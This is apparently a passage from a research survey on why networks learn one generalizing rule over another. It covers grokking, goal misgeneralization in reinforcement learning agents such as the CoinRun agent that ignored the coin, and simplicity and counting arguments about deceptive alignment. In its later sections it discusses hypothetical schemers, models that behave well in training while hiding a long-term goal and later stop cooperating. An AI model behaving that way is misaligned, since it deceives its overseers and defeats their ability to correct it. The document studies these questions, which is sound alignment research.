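The researchers built a simple simulation to check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Grokking occurred when the general circuit was slower to learn but more efficient. When both circuits learned at the same speed, there was no delay. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never grew, and test loss stayed high.

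The general circuit can be more efficient because a memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already gets new examples right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each memorized example adds 0.5 to the squared norm and that the general rule requires a squared norm of 800 regardless of dataset size. Memorizing 1,000 examples requires a squared norm of 500, which is less than the general rule requires, but memorizing 3,000 examples requires 1,500, which is more. The *critical dataset size*, at which both require the same squared norm, is 1,600 examples.

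### Predictions of partial grokking and reversal

Varma and colleagues tested this account on addition mod 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed a larger norm to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the rotation algorithm did not. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

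The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, which the researchers call "ungrokking". They took networks that had learned the rule perfectly and kept training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below the critical size, where memorizing is more efficient, accuracy on the other inputs collapsed, often to almost zero, even though every remaining example was consistent with the rule. Changing the strength of weight decay didn't affect the final accuracy, as the theory predicts, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. The same reversal appeared on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

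When the training set is near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. The theory allows this "semi-grokking" but doesn't require it. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clear semi-grokking. One such run settled at 83% test accuracy. Another run stayed at about 55% for ten million passes before it reached 100%.

The critical size was less definite than the theory suggests. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The paper calls the critical size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

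They also admit that the explanation is incomplete, because it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their million-step run. They speculate that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias in the same direction. Even so, few theories of deep learning have predicted behavior as odd as ungrokking before anyone had seen it.

### Weight norm, other kinds of model, and model size

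Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the weight norm of the whole network, without distinguishing circuits. They trained networks while holding the norm fixed at different values. Training loss was high when the norm was very small, but it was close to zero once the norm exceeded some threshold. Test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm and rose on either side.

A network that starts with large weights soon finds a solution nearby that fits the training data but generalizes badly. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights toward the middling norm. The time this takes is roughly

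ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

where w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm with the lowest test loss, and γ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

Liu and colleagues used this to produce grokking where it doesn't normally occur. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. The network fitted the training images quickly but improved on test images much later. Holding the weight norm at a small value almost eliminated the delay on arithmetic. The two explanations are compatible, since large starting weights may be one reason a general circuit is slow to form. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on the internal workings of networks, still presents both explanations.

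Grokking doesn't require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data, and in linear regression, though only with a very particular setup. In both cases it disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity.

Adding random bits to each input also lengthened the delay in neural networks, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. These bits give the network more ways to memorize, but the general rule ignores them, so the penalty on complexity eventually removes the network's reliance on them. A proxy, unlike a random bit, helps predict the answer, so a penalty on complexity may not remove the network's reliance on it.

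These experiments mostly varied the length of training and the amount of data. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, varied network size instead, training transformers of different widths on division mod 97 for up to 400,000 steps. As width increased, the networks first became able to fit the training data, while test loss rose. Test loss fell and test accuracy improved only at greater widths.

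"Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" argues that the two are the same process, in which slowly learned patterns that generalize well replace faster-learned ones that don't. It also reports that larger networks generalized on a task where smaller ones, trained for the same number of steps, only memorized. But larger networks usually learn more per step, so they may have been further along in the same process. The result shows that size can substitute for training time on this task, but not that size changes the solution a network ends up with.

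### From the general rule to the intended goal

Grokking, the delayed shift from memorizing to generalizing, seems to support a hopeful argument about scale. Memorizing takes more capacity as data accumulates, while a general rule takes the same amount, so with enough data and training a network should replace its memorized answers with a general rule. Larger networks may do so sooner. If the intended goal is the general rule, scale should favor it.

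The phrase "the general rule" implies that only one fits the data, but in the four-bit example at least two do: the majority of the first three bits (the intended rule) and the fourth bit (the proxy). To compare them with memorizing, suppose the single unit from that example also has a private feature for each training input, as in the earlier calculation about shortcuts. Its output must again have the correct sign and be at least 1 away from zero. A lookup table then needs a weight of 1 for each of the eight inputs, so its squared norm is 8. The squared norm is 3 for the majority rule and 1 for the fourth-bit rule.

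| Squared weight norm | Eight original examples | After adding 1100 with the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 8 | 9 |
| Majority of first three (intended) | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth bit (proxy) | 1 | 5 |

With the original examples, weight decay favors abandoning the lookup table, and it favors the proxy over the intended rule even more strongly. The solution with the smallest weight penalty is the 3-to-1 mixture that the single unit approached earlier, which also mostly follows the fourth bit.

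More data of the same kind would not help. A critical dataset size exists only because memorizing more examples takes larger weights, and neither rule has anything to memorize as long as both fit every example. A single exception to the fourth bit reverses which of the two pure rules has the lower total, because correcting it adds 4 to the total for a network that follows that bit. So the reasoning behind grokking gives some hope when a proxy sometimes fails in training, although the Waterbirds experiments showed that large networks may memorize the exceptions anyway.

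Miller and colleagues explain grokking by explicitly assuming that the least complex solutions to the task generalize best, which is also the assumption behind the hopeful argument. This assumption is reasonable for modular arithmetic when a random part of the table is held back for testing, but not for the four-bit example.

The simulation by Varma and colleagues can also stand for a contest between a goal and a proxy, if we relabel its circuits. There are three cases:

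- **The intended goal is slower to learn but more efficient.** Longer training moves the network from the proxy to the goal, as hoped.
- **The proxy is both faster to learn and more efficient.** The network learns the proxy and stays with it, like the simulated network whose general circuit never grew.
- **The proxy is slower to learn but more efficient.** The network starts with the intended goal and later moves to the proxy.

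The last case is the most worrying, because test accuracy would stay perfect throughout. The move between rules would show up only on inputs where they disagree, as in experiments that train agents for longer when a proxy is available.

Which case applies depends partly on how the network represents its inputs. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that minimum-norm solutions favor features with large values. If the first three bits took the values −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, the majority rule would have a squared weight norm of 0.75, which is lower than the fourth bit's. A larger network could favor either rule by representing its features with larger values.

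*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same premises. It describes an agent that has memorized a complicated policy in a rich environment. A far simpler circuit that searches for good actions could replace much of that policy. It would take over wherever the memorized behavior is more complex than the search circuit plus a description of when to use it. Training selects this circuit only for matching the right behavior in training, so its preferences elsewhere could be almost anything. The post shares the optimists' view that larger models and more data speed up grokking, but treats this as a danger.

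That story is speculative, and it works only if the search circuit is simpler than every other way of generalizing, not just simpler than memorizing. The hopeful argument has the same weakness. Both compare their favored solution with a lookup table, but almost any useful rule is simpler than a lookup table once there is enough data.

### How far grokking reaches

It is also unclear how relevant grokking is to large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar say that it is not a practical concern in training the most advanced models, and that attempts to see it in realistic settings had failed as of 2025. It occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the data grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have usually had to enlarge the starting weights to produce it. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote a 2023 review of grokking papers by Quintin Pope, who worried that results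 from such simplified settings wouldn't carry over to more realistic ones.

Jeffares and van der Schaar still think grokking is useful for testing general theories of deep learning, as long as explaining it doesn't become an end in itself. The circuit-efficiency account does reasonably well by that standard. Its main idea is that training under a norm penalty moves toward whichever solution fits the data with the smallest norm, and this could apply to any pair of solutions. Jeffares and van der Schaar also mention work by Murty and colleagues in 2023, in which performance on data from outside the training domain kept improving after ordinary validation performance had leveled off. Longer training can therefore sometimes favor the solution that works more widely.

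Longer training doesn't always produce the general rule. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A model with 1,460 parameters got all four right. Models with about 5,000, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters got all the training problems right but failed on the four left out. The largest still failed on them after 1.5 million training steps.

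This apparent evidence that size encourages memorizing comes from a very small test, with only 196 training sums. Varma and colleagues had already noted that when few inputs are possible, even all of them together may fall short of the critical dataset size. In that case memorizing is the more efficient solution, and no amount of training should lead to grokking.

The long run may also have applied less weight decay than its length suggests. The settings listed for the largest model combine a very low learning rate with mild weight decay, which together shrink each weight by at most about one part in a million per step. If the long run used these settings, its 1.5 million steps applied no more total decay than about 1,500 steps in Nanda and colleagues' setup, where grokking took about 10,000 steps.

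The smallest model had not learned arithmetic in general either. With numbers up to 19, it solved none of the new addition problems and fewer than 5% of the new subtraction problems.

Experiments in which data never repeats may be more relevant to the pretraining of language models, which usually see most of their text only once or a few times. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, using new random sums at every step. Training and test loss fell together without a delay, dropping suddenly as the network learned to produce different digits of the answer. When they limited the training data to 700 sums, the network grokked.

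*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* reports a suggestion by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum that large models may be grokking all the time, with many small shifts blending into one smooth loss curve. A commenter on the post replied that the setups that produce grokking differ materially from language-model training. The commenter thought the more basic lesson of grokking was that simple, general solutions often exist but work only once many parts of a network line up.

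If pretraining data rarely repeats, a model may never go through a long stage of pure memorizing. Training would then select among rules from early on, and the fact that a lookup table must grow with the data would do little to determine whether the model learns the intended rule or a proxy.

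## 2022–2026: which goal reinforcement learning agents learn when two goals fit

Compared with grokking, experiments on agents in simple games more directly test which of two general rules a network will learn. In reinforcement learning, a network repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. If an unintended goal calls for the same actions as the intended one in every training level, the agent gets the same rewards whichever goal it pursues.

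*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. If an agent merely gets stuck or wanders at random, that is a failure of capability instead.

### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a two-dimensional game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

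An agent can pick up many coins without seeking them, because the coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek the coin out, and the small difference may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere, although it had never seen one in the other 80%.

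It was harder to train agents not to rely on location in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

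The CoinRun agent learned two different proxies, one in each of two parts that shared most of their network. The critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, learned to value reaching the wall at the end of a level, and gave high estimates there whether or not a coin was present. The actor, which chooses the moves, learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

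Simplicity may not be the only reason agents learn proxies. In another maze, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including those it had no use for. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn partly because the agent succeeds at it more often than at opening chests.

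### Color, shape and the random seed

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy was a location. Langosco and colleagues also tested a choice between two visual features. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests it had learned to look for the color rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this result. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. So in many trials the agent may have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

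Researchers in a follow-up study built a simpler maze where the objects were always visible, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, each with a different random seed that determined the network's starting weights and training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, but several had no preference and were just as competent.

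When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The researchers attribute this split to agents having learned to use different color channels, although it could look as if some had learned shape and others color.

The agent's input consists of separate red, green and blue images. A yellow line appears in both the red and the green image, so an agent can find it using either one. An agent that relies on the green image can't distinguish a green line on a black background from the yellow line used in training. The green line doesn't appear in the red image, so an agent that relies on that image goes to the gem.

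To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents against black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for shape or color.

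The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization because the line is visible in only one color channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split about evenly, which the researchers could not explain.

Another 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels. Only one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter who trained only ten agents would probably have missed that outcome.

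In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied how the input encoded two goals. Their agent had to find cheese, which lay on a dish in most training levels. The input marked the cheese in one channel and the dish in up to six identical channels. With one channel each, agents mostly learned to go to the cheese, even when few training levels placed the cheese and dish apart. Adding more dish channels made agents significantly more likely to go to the dish.

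The earlier minimum-norm calculation for shortcuts suggests why. Suppose a linear model must output 1 when the cheese and the dish are together. If each object has one channel, the solution with the smallest weights draws half the output from each. If the dish has six channels, every channel gets a weight of 1/7, so the dish supplies six-sevenths of the output. The extra channels let the model get the same output from the dish with smaller weights, even though the dish is no simpler as an object. The agents were not linear models, but the effect went in the same direction.

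### How rare the exceptions can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied how often the proxy has to fail in training. They call a level "distinguishing" if following the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward, as when the cheese is not on the dish. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels.

Suppose the best possible total reward in any level is at most 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, the agent that follows the proxy scores well enough to be the result of training.

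For example, if one level in 1,000 distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy and training gets within 0.01 of the best average, the agent may still pursue the proxy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't address.

In the experiments, the share of training levels that had to distinguish the intended goal from the proxy varied by task, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. When the proxy was a corner of the maze, agents continued to misgeneralize until the share reached about 10%, and the threshold was similar in a version of the keys and chests task. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough.

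Longer training should reduce ε, and so rule out the proxy at smaller values of α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish maze by extending ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million, which helped slightly. When 0.1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after step 200 million. With smaller shares, the improvement leveled off, and ordinary training for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most of the alternative methods did in 200 million.

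This result may be less discouraging than it looks, because even the longer runs included very little experience of the rare distinguishing levels. If 0.01% of levels are distinguishing, a run of 1,500 million steps includes roughly 150,000 steps in those levels. Agents trained with 0.1% were still misgeneralizing at step 200 million, after about 200,000 such steps. So the runs don't show whether training for much longer would have worked. They also used only three seeds per setting.

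If α is zero, however, the theorem applies no matter how small ε becomes, so longer training can't rule out the proxy.

The alternative methods use an adversary that picks training levels to maximize the agent's *regret*, the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. If following the proxy loses the agent 0.5 reward in some level, the adversary can choose that level repeatedly, however rare it was in the original mix. A second theorem shows that an agent trained to within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary also comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

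In practice, adversaries generally did better than ordinary training, but one did worse in the keys and chests task because it estimated regret badly. When none of the original levels distinguished the two goals, an adversary could still succeed if it could create such levels by editing others. The method also needs a reward that is correct in those levels.

### When longer training moves an agent off the proxy

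In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when an agent should abandon a simple policy. They measure complexity by the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which is roughly how precisely the parameters must be set for a policy to keep its performance. λ is close to the share of parameter settings, one of the measures of simplicity in the four-bit example.

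The theory describes an idealized learner that weighs all parameter settings by how well they have performed. After n episodes, it favors the policy with the lowest value of approximately

n × regret + λ log n

The first term grows faster than the second, so a complex policy with lower regret eventually replaces a simpler one with higher regret. If the intended policy's λ is larger than the proxy's by 1 and its average reward is higher by 0.001, the learner switches to the intended policy after about 9,100 episodes. If the reward difference is only 0.0001, the switch happens after about 117,000 episodes.

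The researchers tested the predicted order of stages in a small grid world. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose.

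In this case, longer training moved an agent from a simple proxy to the intended goal, but following the proxy had lost the agent reward in well over half of its episodes. If both policies have zero regret, only the λ log n term remains, and the formula predicts that more experience strengthens the preference for the simpler policy. With a difference of 1 in λ, going from 1,000 episodes to a million multiplies the odds in favor of the simpler policy by 1,000. If that policy is the proxy, longer training should make the agent more likely to learn it instead of the intended goal. The grid-world experiment did not test this prediction.

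### Earlier goals persist through later training

All the agents described so far trained on one task, starting from random weights. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents on a single goal and 96 on one goal and then another, with 3 million steps for each stage. The goals were objects, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, placed in small mazes.

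The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colors and shapes that no agent had trained on. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, similar to a chess rating. These scores still correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

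Shape usually mattered more than color, which seems to contradict the results from the earlier mazes. But the objects in those mazes were often only a few pixels in size, whereas Brown and Young drew each one in a 16-by-16-pixel square. The network design also differed. Color still mattered more than shape in some cases. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds, although one trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects. Black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest influence.

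Agents kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new feature developed only weakly, much as in gradient starvation. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses far less than one trained only on the red cross.

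Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It does not look inside the network, but simulates how a few hidden values would change if training adjusted them directly to earn more reward:

1. Each agent has a value for every feature, such as red or cross. The value v of an object is the sum of the values of its features.
2. If the object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).
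3. Training on an object raises its value toward a ceiling of 1/τ, where τ reflects how imperfectly the agents pursue their goals. The best fit was τ = 0.698, which gives a ceiling of about 1.43 and a probability of 81%.
4. The features of the object share the increase in proportion to their *salience*, a measure of how readily the network learns them. The next stage of training starts from the values the last one left behind.

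In the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of others. Without those side effects, and with all values starting at zero, the fitted saliences of about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond give these results:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
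| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.81 when the second stage begins. The value of the red cross can therefore rise only 0.62 before it reaches the ceiling, and the cross shape gets about two thirds of that. The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, even though it was trained on a cross last. Reversing the order of the stages leaves the value of red unchanged but more than doubles the value of crosses.

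The full model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, including 190 from additional experiments with distracting objects. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gave every outcome equal probability. A version that used only the last goal had an error of 0.204, so the earlier goal clearly matters. A version that used both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153, so order makes little difference on average, though it matters a good deal when the goals share a feature.

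Brown and Young mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and earlier goals, citing grokking as a reason. In their own model, however, the values stop changing once an object reaches its ceiling, so further training on the same object would leave the old preferences in place. Each stage of their experiments was too short to settle whether longer training would weaken these influences.

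### No test of network size

None of the experiments that found these effects of input coding, seeds and training history varied network size. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues each used a single network design, and Brown and Young gave every agent the same 4.8 million parameters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied seeds, colors and backgrounds. Elliott and colleagues' theory makes a prediction about the amount of experience, not network size. Any conclusion about larger networks is therefore a guess, although these studies do provide evidence about training length and other influences on goals.

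Which of two goals an agent will learn is hard to guess from their descriptions in English. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" sound about equally simple, but which one an agent learned depended on its color channels, the number of pixels the object covered and its random seed. An agent's earlier goals can also make one feature easier to use than another. A larger network might be better at recognizing shapes or combining channels, and so learn a different goal.

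A direct test would need many agents of each size, because one small agent and one large agent could differ by chance. In the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a training run took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, training 100 agents at each of five sizes would take about 330 hours of processor time, though the larger networks would take longer.

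## 2022–2026: arguments about which goals are cheap to represent

The game agents had to learn what cheese or a yellow line looks like while they were learning what to seek. A language model, by contrast, learns a huge number of concepts from text before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. This matters for the old argument that we should expect proxies because human values are complicated. If a full description of what people want takes a million bits and a crude proxy takes a thousand, a preference for short descriptions strongly favors the proxy.

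The usual reply is that a model with a detailed representation of the world already contains the concept of what people want, so its goal doesn't need to encode that concept again. The goal only needs a *pointer* that picks out the existing concept as what to pursue.

### The cost of pointing

Suppose a model has a million concepts and one of them has to become its goal. If every concept has a label of the same length, each label takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million. The label for "honesty" is then as long as the label for "gold coin", even though honesty is a more complex concept.

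An efficient code would give shorter labels to common concepts. A concept that accounts for a fraction q of all uses gets a label of about log₂(1/q) bits, or about 10 bits if it accounts for one use in a thousand and 20 bits if it accounts for one in a million. The table uses invented numbers to compare an intended goal with a proxy under different assumptions.

| Bits needed to specify the goal | Intended goal | Proxy | Gap |
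|---|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Labels of equal length | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Shorter labels for common concepts, proxy used 1,000 times as often | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Labels of equal length, intended goal combines four concepts | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Scale could greatly narrow the gap in description length between the intended goal and the proxy if a small model lacks the intended concept and a larger one has it. Once a model has both concepts, further growth does little. If labels are all the same length, going from a million concepts to a billion lengthens the labels for both the goal and the proxy from 20 bits to 30. If more common concepts get shorter labels, the gap depends only on how much more common one concept is than the other, which need not change with model size.

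Pointing to a concept the model already has also removes most of the proxy's simplicity advantage, but it doesn't make the intended goal simpler than the proxy. The argument assumes that the intended goal matches one or a few of the model's concepts. If larger models represent the world with stranger concepts, as Christiano and colleagues feared when they compared honest reporters with human simulators, the right concept could become harder to find with scale.

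Carlsmith says complex concepts would also be harder to point to if a model stored its concepts in a numbered list, with the simplest first. "Pleasure" might take 23 parameters to represent and be number 15 on the list, while "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, might take 10,000 parameters and be number 125,355. Writing those positions in binary takes 4 and 17 digits, so pointing to "wabi-sabi" takes only 13 more bits, though representing it takes thousands more parameters. Carlsmith adds that even this small difference depends on the network having some reason to store its concepts in that order.

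### Hubinger's three kinds of model

Hubinger's 2019 posts had warned that a simplicity bias might encourage deceptive models. A later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), gives the full argument. A *deceptively aligned* model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough to eliminate simple proxies, like running to the right in CoinRun, and that only models with a full understanding of what the designers want can do well. Three kinds of model would then get equally high reward:

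- An *internally aligned* model has the designers' goal written directly into it as its objective.
- A *corrigibly aligned* model has the objective of finding out what the designers want and doing it. It needs a pointer to the right source, such as a particular person's instructions.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term objective, such as having as many gold coins as possible in the distant future.

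Hubinger divides each model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions and an objective. He assumes that the first two are the same in all three kinds of model, so only the objective affects which is simplest. In an example with invented numbers, the internally aligned model's objective might take 100,000 bits, the corrigible model's pointer 200 and the deceptive model's gold-coin objective 20. A more complicated intended goal would lengthen the first and probably the second, but not the third. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favors deception if the designers' goal is complicated enough.

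The deceptive model is slower because it has to work out repeatedly that behaving well now will serve its long-term goal. A bias toward fast computation would make such a model less likely. But Hubinger expects developers to move away from that bias, because they build larger networks so that the extra computation can find simpler algorithms that generalize better. In his view, the optimists are right that larger networks find simpler solutions, but the simplest solution is a deceptive model.

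Hubinger's evidence against a speed bias is double descent, in which the smallest model that can fit the training data generalizes worst. This evidence is fairly weak because it uses parameter count as a stand-in for computation, and because much of the effect disappears when training stops early.

An audience member objected that a deceptive model has to represent the training objective as well as its own goal, which should make it more complex. Hubinger replied that the deceptive model infers what training rewards as it runs, using the same representation of the world that the other models have. This requires extra computation, but the model's weights don't have to store the training objective as a second goal.

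That answers the objection, but it also makes the corrigible model simpler to represent. If a model can work out what the designers want from its picture of the world, a short pointer to the result would serve as an aligned objective. The relevant comparison is then between the pointer and the gold-coin goal, and the length of the 100,000-bit objective no longer matters.

Hubinger thinks the pointer is hard to get right because "what this person says", "what the head of the company says" and "what is stored on this computer" usually agree, and each wrong version loses some reward. A deceptive model avoids this problem, since any improvement in its understanding of the designers immediately improves its behavior. Hubinger reached the same conclusion for training in which the order of events matters, where turning an early proxy into a long-term goal is a small change that quickly raises reward,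 while perfecting a proxy or a pointer takes many steps.

Nobody knows how large the deceptive model's advantage is. Hubinger said an advantage of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, but one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### A simple goal or a simple model

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith calls deceptive models of this kind *schemers* and questions whether having a simpler goal makes a model simpler overall. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when it can safely stop cooperating. If this reasoning takes extra parameters as well as extra time, it could cancel the reduction in complexity from the simpler goal. In the invented example, the schemer's goal is 180 bits shorter than the corrigible pointer, so 200 extra bits for this reasoning would make the schemer more complex overall.

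Carlsmith also made two rough estimates of how many parameters a simpler goal could save in a model with a trillion of them. In the first, he assumes that the goal has to contain its own copy of a concept like honesty. If at most 1% of the parameters represent concepts of that complexity, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving one out would save at most about a millionth of the model.

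In the second estimate, the goal needs only a pointer to one of the model's concepts. If the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, labels of 50 bits are enough to distinguish them. A goal with an average label therefore takes at most 50 more bits to specify than the simplest possible goal. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how training selects for simplicity, and the disagreement about that matters more than the estimates themselves. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other uses, and in a trillion-parameter model, 50 extra parameters make almost no difference. But Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming that the more complex a model is, the less likely training is to pick it. If each extra bit halves that probability, a 50-bit advantage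 multiplies the odds by about 10^15. The random-parameter experiments found an upper bound of roughly this form for small networks, but they studied rules on seven bits, not goals.

If training also selected strongly for simple goals and its course didn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, even if that goal were maximizing hydrogen and training had been entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. Perhaps concepts that were important during training are easier to turn into goals, but then the intended goal and reward itself should also be easy to turn into goals, since both are prominent in training.

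Carlsmith also argues that a bias toward simple rules helps networks make predictions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but that goals are not predictions, and unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for a simple one to match. So even if larger networks do better on test data because they prefer simple rules, that is no reason to expect the simplest goal to be the intended one.

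Carlsmith's overall view was that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

### Counting goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than the length of their descriptions. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. If every goal that leads to high reward were equally likely, most models would be schemers.

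In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They use an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers by training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong almost everywhere else, so counting functions predicts that the network will fail on new problems, yet such networks do generalize. Counting also wrongly predicts that wider networks will do worse, because they can express more of the bad functions.

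Networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail to generalize, though ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on test data. Many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds.

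Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat possibilities as equally likely just because we know of no reason to prefer one, since the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They also doubt that models have a separate slot for a goal that training could fill with almost anything. In their view, a goal is a way of summarizing behavior, so there is no prior set of goals to count.

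They think the actual biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it detects a real opportunity. The first point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because each step can then be fairly shallow.

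Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that Bob recently played golf in a place with far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but we have little reason to change our guess about the restaurant.

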